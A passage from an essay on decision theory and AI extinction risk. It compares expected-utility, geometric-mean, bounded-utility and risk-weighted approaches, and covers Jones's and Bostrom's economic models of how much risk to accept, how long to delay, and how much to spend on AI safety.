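Bernoulli's explanation doesn't apply to that scale either. An extra ducat does less good for a rich man, but the scale from 0 to 100 already allows for this, because equal steps on it are equally large improvements. Taking square roots of these values expresses a dislike of risk that goes beyond the diminishing benefits of wealth. Some philosophers doubt that such a dislike makes sense. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reports that John Broome thinks it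 is at best ambiguous to ask how much better one outcome is than another. One way to give the question a definite meaning is to measure value by choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility. Values set that way already include a person's attitude to risk, so taking square roots would count it twice.

### A shortcut that fails for large gambles

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed a way to estimate a certainty equivalent from the mean and variance alone:

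certainty equivalent ≈ mean − ½ × risk aversion × variance

Here risk aversion measures how sharply the utility function bends at the mean. It equals −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For a square-root utility function, it is 1 divided by twice the mean. The formula works like the variance penalty from the previous section, except that the utility function determines the penalty's size.

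The approximation is very accurate for small risks. With square-root utility, a coin toss between values 50 and 60 has a certainty equivalent of 54.886, and the formula gives the same figure to three decimal places. For Fast, risk aversion is 1/110, and the formula gives 55 − ½ × 2475/110 = 43.75, but the true certainty equivalent is 30.25. The formula gives 36.7 for Halt, so it ranks Fast above Halt, the reverse of the ranking under square-root utility.

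The error comes mostly from extinction. The formula approximates the utility curve with a parabola that fits closely near the mean. At value 0, which represents extinction, the parabola gives about 2.8 but the true utility is 0, so the approximation greatly understates how bad extinction is. At value 100, the parabola gives 9.8 and the true utility is 10, a much smaller error.

Small risks are also a poor guide to how someone should treat large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin cites Arrow's proof that a person with a smooth utility function will always accept a small enough stake in a favourable bet, however risk-averse they are about large stakes. This is because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. A government may be sensible to rank small projects by their mean outcomes, but this doesn't show that it should rank policies that way when extinction is possible.

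### Doubling the world at 51%

Some people would use the plain mean even for the largest gambles. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the existing one. Bankman-Fried said he would accept it.

If two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one, the mean value after the bet is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the starting value. A person who maximises the mean must accept, and if they win they must accept the same bet again with everything they have. Each round multiplies the mean by 1.02. After ten rounds the mean is 1.22 times the starting value, but all of it comes from a 0.51¹⁰ chance (about 1 in 840) of having 1,024 Earths, and in every other case nothing is left. After 100 rounds, the mean is more than seven times the starting value and the chance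 of survival is below one in 10²⁹.

The long-run argument for the mean works in reverse here, because each bet risks everything and repeating it makes ruin nearly certain. A casino that repeats a favourable bet is nearly certain to profit because it risks only a small part of its money each time.

A defender of the mean can answer that the example depends heavily on its assumptions. If the second Earth is worth less than about 96% of the first, the bet lowers the mean and even a risk-neutral person should refuse it. With square-root utility, a 51% chance of doubling the world has only 0.72 times the expected utility of keeping it, and the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds about 71%. Most people's reluctance could therefore come from doubting that a second Earth is as valuable as the first. But someone who thinks the value does double, and who has no aversion to risk,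 has to accept near-certain extinction in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous number of worlds. Giving up risk neutrality at this scale seems more reasonable to me.

### Would the geometric mean be a better guide?

Professional gamblers evaluate bets of this kind differently. They multiply outcomes together because their winnings compound from one bet to the next. Suppose a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Mean wealth rises by 5% with each toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many tosses a typical player loses about 5% per toss.

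The geometric mean measures this typical growth. To calculate it, we raise each outcome to the power of its probability and multiply the results. For the coin toss it is 1.5^0.5 × 0.6^0.5 = 0.95. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, is to choose the stake with the highest geometric mean. According to the investment firm Elm Wealth (2016), for a bet that pays even money this stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the player's wealth, where p is the chance of winning. At Cowen's odds of 51%, a gambler who follows the rule would stake 2% of the world, but never all of it.

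The advice only works when the gambler can choose how much to stake. It also assumes a particular utility function, because maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth. Ross (1999) objects that people who present it as the only rational rule are in effect calling every other utility function irrational. A person who makes only one choice, with no later bets to grow the winnings, needs some other reason to use the logarithm.

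A more serious problem is that any chance of extinction makes the geometric mean zero, because extinction is valued at zero and zero raised to any positive power makes the whole product zero. Halt has a 10% chance of extinction, so its geometric mean is 0. Tested, Fast and Rushed also score 0, as does certain extinction. Maximising the geometric mean sensibly rules out risking extinction when there is a safe alternative, but it can't rank policies that all carry some risk of extinction.

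We could try to make the rule usable by giving extinction a small positive value. If that value is 1, Halt has a geometric mean of 28.8 and Tested has 28.2. If it is 2, Tested has the higher mean, at 32.3 compared with 30.9 for Halt. The choice between the two most cautious policies then depends on which value we pick, and nobody has a good reason to pick one over the other.

Another repair compares the chances of extinction first, and uses the geometric mean of the other outcomes only to break ties. This ranks the policies sensibly, with Halt first and Rushed last. But it also ranks a policy with a 10% risk of extinction and a future of value 1 if humanity survives above one with a 10.1% risk and a future of value 100. Under this rule, no improvement in the value of the future can justify even the smallest extra risk of extinction, which violates the continuity axiom.

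### Ceilings on utility and tiny probabilities

A utility function with a ceiling avoids both the endless doubling and the zeros. Suppose the value of the future, v, has no upper limit, but utility is v/(v + 100). Utility is then 0 at extinction and 0.5 at value 100, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Someone who starts at value 1 would accept Cowen's bet there and again at value 2, but would stop at value 4, because the next doubling adds too little utility to justify the risk.

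Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling also has drawbacks. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

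Beckstead and Thomas argue that there are only three ways to respond. A reckless theory recommends taking the final ticket over the first. A timid theory at some point rejects a tiny increase in risk, however large the reward. The third option is to give up transitivity and rank each ticket above the one before it, even though the last is no better than the first. Maximising expected value is timid if value has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

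*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his objections is that avoiding it can make the right choice depend on distant events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This could happen if the total value of history had a ceiling. If the ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, the total would already be closer to the ceiling, and there would be less to gain from a risky policy today. It would be very strange if the right speed for developing AI depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But it also seems wrong to give up a good future for a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a better one. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) takes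 a middle position, that rational people can differ, within limits, in how much weight they give to extreme risks.

This dispute doesn't affect the ranking of the four example policies, because no outcome has a probability below 10% or a value above 100. It would matter if Rushed also had a one-in-a-billion chance of a future worth 10¹². That would add 1,000 points to its mean and put it far ahead of the others, despite its 55% risk of extinction. With the utility function v/(v + 100), the same addition would raise its expected utility by less than one billionth. Before relying on a mean, it is therefore worth checking whether removing the least likely outcomes changes the ranking. If it does, the decision depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

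A ceiling on utility doesn't solve the earlier problem of futures far worse than extinction. Solving that would also require a floor, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to believe in, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

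## How much extinction risk do economic models accept in exchange for the benefits of AI?

Expected utility theory doesn't specify how curved the utility function should be, so it can't by itself determine how much extinction risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI. Economists have tried to estimate this amount from the values governments already place on preventing deaths. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines a planner who maximises everyone's expected wellbeing, and asks when that planner should continue with AI and when they should stop. The figures below come from Jones's 2023 working paper.

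### Trading growth against survival

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person (what people can buy and use) grows at a rate g, and there is a risk δ each year that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Survivors keep the higher consumption for ever.

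One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, but puts a fraction δ of everything people have at risk. The two balance when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ

The left side measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones uses a typical value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average consumption of $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. He sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, a figure he describes as completely made up. The right side is then 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

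As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth a larger multiple of a year's consumption, because they lose more by dying and gain less from extra money. How quickly the multiple rises depends on gamma, applied here to consumption. With logarithmic utility, where gamma is 1, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for the multiple to rise from 6 to 10. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, over which a 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a gamma of 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%.

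| Gamma | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start the AI under any of the three values of gamma. With logarithmic utility, doubling the annual risk, which is an invented number, therefore changes the planner's choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using the AI at all. The choice is this sensitive because the target level of consumption changes by a factor of 2.7 for every change of 1 in g/δ.

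Jones points out that rich and poor people should also give different answers, because extra consumption helps the poor more. With a gamma of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. At a risk of 2% a year, this person would run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction, while the average American would not run it at all. Most people in the world consume far less than the average American, so the model would probably justify more risk if it used global average consumption instead of American figures.

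### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones's other model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk. The planner either adopts AI, which immediately kills everyone with probability δ, or forgoes it and keeps 2% growth. The model gives the highest δ the planner should accept. The benefit is either 10% growth or an immediate "singularity", an explosion of progress that makes consumption infinite. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

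| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, going from fast growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because utility has a ceiling whenever gamma is above 1. If death has utility 0 and a year of average American life has utility 6, then utility with a gamma of 2 is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Ten times today's consumption gives a utility of 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7.

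Infinite wealth therefore raises the utility of each year of life by only a sixth, from 6 to 7. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, the planner should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, because a 6/7 chance of utility 7 is worth the same as a guaranteed utility of 6. But after discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, the 7.1% in the table.

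At a gamma of 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses gammas above 1. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same recklessness, with an enormous number of years in place of infinite wealth.

The low cutoffs depend on capping utility at 7, which is a strong assumption. It means that no amount of wealth could make a year of life much better than it already is for an average American. This may be true of buying more of the same goods, but people who hope for a very good future usually also hope for things like an end to mental illness or forms of art and friendship that nobody has experienced yet. The cap rules out a future as good as the best one on the scale for our four policies, which is worth two and a half times as much as Halt's most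 likely future.

### Longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk much more than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption improves years that people would have lived anyway, and soon brings utility close to its upper limit. An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, and Jones's planner values that year no less when the person has already lived many.

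Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate brings the total to 2%. If we ignore growth, a constant benefit that lasts forever is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its annual amount. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and raises this multiple to 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify accepting up to a 25% risk of extinction. Gains in consumption raise the acceptable risk by a few more percentage points.

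Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate until the total rate, which includes the death rate, is 0.55% a year without AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend lives, the cutoff for a gamma of 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because the total rate falls to 0.05% and a future in which humanity survives counts for 11 times as much as it would at 0.55%.

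I would not put much weight on the 91%. It depends on a discount rate that almost exactly cancels the other terms, and the cutoff approaches 100% as the total rate with AI approaches zero. Part of the effect comes from population growth, since the birth rate stays fixed while fewer people die. Jones gives a simpler example with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. The planner should then accept a risk of up to 50%.

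We can compare these cutoffs with the extinction risk that each of the other three example policies adds relative to Halt. Moving from Halt to Tested lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 80%, which is equivalent to adding a one-time extinction risk of 11%. Fast adds 39% and Rushed adds 50%. With a gamma of 2, Jones's planner should reject all three if AI brings only wealth, but should prefer Tested to Halt if AI brings fast growth and halves the death rate. Only a planner with nearly logarithmic utility would prefer Fast or Rushed to Halt.

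### Counting only people who are alive now

Bostrom gets much higher figures by focusing on length of life. He takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations, and assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

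In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence immediately or never. Remaining life expectancy is 40 years without the launch and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97%. The result depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

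Most people don't treat years of life this way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He therefore adds a utility function in which each extra quality-adjusted life-year (a year weighted by how good it is to live) adds less utility than the one before. How quickly these gains shrink depends on a parameter, gamma. He takes a medium value of 0.26 from studies in health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives. At the medium value, utility is proportional to the number of quality-adjusted life-years raised to the power 0.74.

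This lowers the cutoff very little. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, and 35^0.74 is about 13.9. Launching has the higher expected utility if the chance of survival is above 1/13.9, or 7.2%, so the planner can accept a risk of up to about 93%. Even with a gamma of 0.35, the cutoff is 90%. Gamma would have to be about 0.97 to bring it down to 10%.

Discounting changes the result far more. At Bostrom's medium rate, each year of life counts 3% less than the year before, so the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. The table applies his assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

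| Assumptions | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% |
| Gamma of 0.26 | 93% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, gamma of 0.26 | 35% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, gamma of 0.26 | 61% |

These figures are still high, but quoting only the 97% is misleading when they range from 35% to 97%. Estimates of gamma may also not apply here, because nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

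### Why we can't compare the two gammas

Jones's planner becomes cautious at a gamma of 2, while Bostrom uses 0.26. The lower number doesn't show that Bostrom is more tolerant of risk, because the two gammas measure different things. Jones's gamma measures how fast extra consumption loses value within a year of life, and his planner then adds up the years with no diminishing returns to the total. Bostrom's gamma applies diminishing returns to the total itself.

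If an AI would double everyone's lifespan and do nothing else, the planner in Jones's example with fixed births should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it, whether gamma is 1, 2 or 3. With Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 and no discounting, the limit is 1 − 2^(−0.74), or 40%. Bostrom's small gamma therefore implies more caution about gambling with years of life than any of Jones's larger values.

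Jones's numbers would not work in Bostrom's formula either. At a gamma of 1 or more, the formula gives zero years of life a utility of minus infinity, so no risk of immediate death would be acceptable. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to the utility of being alive and setting the utility of death at zero.

### How long should we wait for AI to become safer?

Bostrom's timing model adds a third option to launching AI now or never, which is to wait while researchers reduce the risk. In the model, the risk of a catastrophic launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, but about 2.5% of people also die each year and miss their chance of a very long life. The best time to launch is when the loss from another year of deaths starts to outweigh the gain in safety.

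If launching today carries a 50% risk and the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 45%. The chance of a successful launch rises from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, which far outweighs the 2.5% loss from waiting. Later reductions in risk are smaller. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19%, and each further year of waiting reduces existing people's expected remaining life overall.

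The table gives the best delay for a starting risk of 50%, using the formulas in Bostrom's appendices.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
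| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, gamma of 0.26 | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if progress in reducing the risk is fast. If progress is slow, the best delay depends almost entirely on the other assumptions. For example, a 3% discount rate can lengthen it from zero to 29 years. A higher starting risk also lengthens the delay. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31 years even without discounting.

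Bostrom emphasises that most of the delays are short, but the risk that remains at launch, which is between 15% and 25% in the 10% column, deserves as much attention. A decision-maker who follows Bostrom's advice will wait several years and then accept roughly the extinction risk of the Tested policy.

Bostrom also doubts that the risk would fall at a steady rate. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years. Another version of the model lets the decision-maker adjust the length of the pause using safety tests.

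### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper adds up only wellbeing, when people also care about much else, including what happens after their deaths. He thinks very few ordinary people, if asked, would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He suspects that a defender of the paper would have to call these people confused about their own interests, which he regards as an unattractive kind of paternalism.

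Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive. An old person might favour a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person might favour speed for the sake of a grandparent, so he expects the effects to roughly cancel out. This reasoning doesn't cover people who also care about children not yet born.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection would apply even if all of Bostrom's figures were correct. A supporter of an early launch could correctly reply that people who will die during a delay have not consented to it either, but causing a new risk of death usually requires more justification than failing to remove an old one.

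Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom notes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill a randomly chosen 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. But anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should prefer this to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

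Bostrom answers that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never claimed such a risk was acceptable. He also suggests that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These distinctions are reasonable, but they mean that the decision depends partly on considerations the model leaves out, whether the risk at launch is 20% or 97%.

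The model also assumes that everyone receives the longer life. Suppose only a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the cutoff for the average is 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so any risk would shorten their life expectancy. Bostrom acknowledges that the benefits might go disproportionately to some countries and developers, but leaves this outside the paper's scope. He does examine who gains from launching sooner, and argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch, so a planner who gives priority to the worst-off should usually launch earlier.

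The objection about future generations matters most, because a small concession to it would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives existing people the highest life expectancy, about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

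A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, takes humanity's survival as the goal. It compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the ongoing risk of other catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a proportion equal to the annual risk of those catastrophes.

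Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Under Binder's rule, the best wait is then 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. With the same launch risk, the best wait in Bostrom's undiscounted model is eight months. Bostrom's wait is shorter because his model counts deaths from age and disease as a harm of delay. Binder's rule leaves them out because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

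Bostrom has written elsewhere about the interests of future generations, and he presents the person-affecting view as one consideration among several. The online version of his paper opens with a warning that the best timing overall depends on factors it doesn't cover. Häggström is unimpressed by such caveats because he fears policymakers will take the conclusions literally. I think the models are useful for showing how much people alive today would lose from a delay, but can't determine how long the delay should be.

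### How much should we pay to reduce the risk?

All of these models take the speed of safety progress as given, but governments could spend money to increase it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes AI is coming anyway and asks how much of our income we should give up to make it safer.

Jones begins with the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. The United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%. This shows that societies sometimes make large sacrifices to avoid risks smaller than 1%, though Jones doesn't claim that the response was the right size.

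The right amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even if future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

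This seems at odds with Jones's earlier model, where a planner with the same gamma of 2 accepted a 4.9% risk in return for fast growth. But even when the benefits are large enough to justify accepting a risk, it can still make sense to spend money reducing it.

Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of output, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. The best level would also be zero in the main example if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

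Counting people who don't yet exist raises the best amount to spend. In the main example, adding a future population only as large as the present one raises it from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. The assumed risk is also low compared with many researchers' estimates. When Jones let the risk vary up to 10%, the average best amount rose to 20.7% of output, without counting future generations.

Jones mentions a 2025 framework by Growiec and Prettner for weighing the benefits of AI against existential catastrophe. Jones also mentions work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell on a "time of perils", when humanity is advanced enough to face serious risks but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Faster growth could be safer in the long run because it would shorten this period, but only if people spend their extra wealth on safety.

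AI companies have too little reason to spend this much themselves, because most of the harm from extinction would fall on people outside the company. Jones concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

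## May a decision-maker give the worst outcomes extra weight?

All the economic models above multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Their planners can be cautious only because extra wealth or years of life become less valuable as people get more of them. But someone could value each additional unit equally and still think that a 20% chance of extinction should get more than 20% of the weight in a decision.

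In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the difference with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility. This fits Alice but not Bob, whose caution is about the gamble as a whole, not the value of any particular sum.

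### How the theory works

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function, r, to the usual utilities and probabilities. The function turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and gives higher probabilities higher numbers.

To score a policy, we order its outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst. For each step up to a better outcome, we multiply the improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one, and add the result to the total. If r(p) = p, the total is the ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², r(p) is smaller than p for every probability between 0 and 1, so possible improvements on the worst outcome count for less than they do in expected utility.

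The calculation for Tested starts at 0, its worst outcome. The policy has an 80% chance of reaching at least 50, which adds 0.8² × 50 = 32, and a 30% chance of gaining another 50, which adds 0.3² × 50 = 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for all four policies.

| Policy | Mean | Calculation with r(p) = p² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 55 | 0 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.3² × 50 | 36.5 |
| Halt | 38 | 0 + 0.9² × 40 + 0.1² × 20 | 32.6 |
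| Fast | 55 | 0 + 0.55² × 100 | 30.25 |
| Rushed | 45 | 0 + 0.45² × 100 | 20.25 |

We can also read the calculation as changing the weight of each outcome. Under Tested, the weight on extinction rises from its probability of 20% to 1 − 0.8² = 36%, while the weight on the very good future falls from 30% to 9%.

With r(p) = p², the worse half of the possible outcomes gets three times the weight of the better half. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that a ratio of five to one is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If r is a power of p, a five-to-one ratio means an exponent just under 2.6. At that exponent, Halt scores 30.5 and Tested 30.3, so only someone close to the limit would choose Halt.

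The scores for Fast and Rushed equal their certainty equivalents under square-root utility. This holds for any policy that can end only at 0 or at some value V, because both methods give p²V, where p is the chance of V. We therefore can't tell from someone's choices among such policies whether they give extra weight to extinction or get less utility from each further point of value. The methods give different figures for Halt and Tested, which have middling outcomes, although they happen to rank the four policies in the same order.

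### Choices that expected utility cannot explain

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices that does distinguish the theories. A lottery draws one of 100 numbered tickets. A person chooses first between Sure and Slight Risk, then between Likelier Prize and Larger Prize.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
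| Slight Risk | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Likelier Prize | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Larger Prize | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose Sure because a guaranteed million seems too good to risk. They also choose Larger Prize because they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance is almost as good as an 11% chance.

No utility function fits both choices. Sure and Slight Risk differ only on tickets 90 to 100, so anyone who prefers Sure must value 11 chances of $1 million above 10 chances of $5 million and one chance of nothing, while anyone who prefers Larger Prize must value them the other way round. Preferring both also violates Independence, because tickets 1 to 89 pay the same within each pair and so shouldn't affect either choice.

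Risk-weighted utility allows a person to prefer both Sure to Slight Risk and Larger Prize to Likelier Prize. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) gives an example with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. Sure then scores 1, against 0.9901 for Slight Risk, and Larger Prize scores 0.02, against 0.0121 for Likelier Prize.

The same numbers work if we replace the prizes with extinction and futures of value 50 and 100. If the world were certain to reach 50, a planner with this risk function would refuse to accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of reaching 100. If extinction were already 89% likely, the same planner would accept an extra 1% risk for the same chance. Many people find it reasonable to be more careful with a safe world than with one that is probably lost, but expected utility theory can't allow for this.

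### Is it rational to choose this way?

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to the Allais choices. We can call the choices irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility theory, or reject the theory. A redescription might include the regret of someone who turns down a guaranteed million and gets nothing. Buchak rejects the theory, at least as an account of what every rational person must do.

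To pursue a goal sensibly, people have to judge how much they value each result and how likely each action is to produce it. Buchak argues that they must also decide how much security to give up for a chance of something better, and that neither the values nor the probabilities can determine this. Expected utility theory assumes that everyone should make this decision the same way, by choosing the best average.

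She also appeals to a theorem by Rabin about moderate risks. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility and their utility function never bends upwards, they must also refuse a toss that could lose $1,000, however much it could win, and hardly anyone is that cautious. A risk function avoids this result because it can account for the first refusal without a curved utility function. With utility equal to money and r(0.5) = 0.47, a person refuses the first toss but accepts one that loses $1,000 or wins $1,200.

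The evidence on why people make the Allais choices is mixed. In a 1968 experiment that Buchak describes, 40% of participants made them, but 80% judged the reasoning behind them more logical than the reasoning behind the standard theory. That share fell to 50% in a second experiment. In a 2003 study that replaced money with health, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, and seven of them explained both decisions. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two seemed to be reacting to losses from a changing starting point, and three did some of each. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this reaction to losses, which he and Buchak both consider irrational, can explain the choices without a new theory. Seven people are too few to settle whether he is right, and the choices wouldn't be rational just because many people make them.

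Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a more technical problem in *Risk writ large*. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the money could lead to a better life or a worse one. When they replaced each prize with a range of possible results, Buchak's example no longer produced the Allais choices unless the ranges were very narrow. Ranges that narrow would mean a person was almost completely certain that the million would improve their life. Buchak replies that the ranges should be lopsided, since money makes very bad results rarer, and that lopsided ranges restore the choices under more plausible assumptions. She adds that people in a thought experiment usually take the prizes at face value.

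Their objection matters for AI policies because every outcome on our lists stands for many different futures. Suppose Tested's middle outcome of 50 is an even chance of 30 or 70. Expected utility theory would let us calculate this mixture's utility once and use it wherever the mixture appears, but risk-weighted utility doesn't. The mixture scores 40 by itself, and replacing 50 with 40 gives Tested a score of 31. But if we list 30 and 70 as separate outcomes, Tested scores 34. The second score is correct, so a planner who follows the theory has to separate every future that differs in value. Buchak sees this as an advantage because the final outcomes are what matter, but it is a serious practical difficulty for anyone who can describe the future only in broad categories.

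### Plans that change when the time comes

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can also make a decision-maker abandon a plan even if they learn nothing unexpected. Suppose a government is on course for a future of value 50, and there is an 11% chance that researchers will offer it a new AI system. The system would have a 10 in 11 chance of raising the value to 100 and a 1 in 11 chance of causing extinction.

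With r(p) = p², the government should decide today to refuse. Refusing guarantees 50. Planning to accept gives a 1% chance of 0, an 89% chance of 50 and a 10% chance of 100, which scores 49.5. But if researchers do offer the system, accepting it scores 100 × (10/11)² = 82.6, so the government will want to accept. Today the very good future has only a 10% chance, which the risk function reduces to a weight of 1%. Once the offer arrives, the chance rises to 91%, and the function reduces that only to 83%. A planner who maximises the mean would want to accept at both times.

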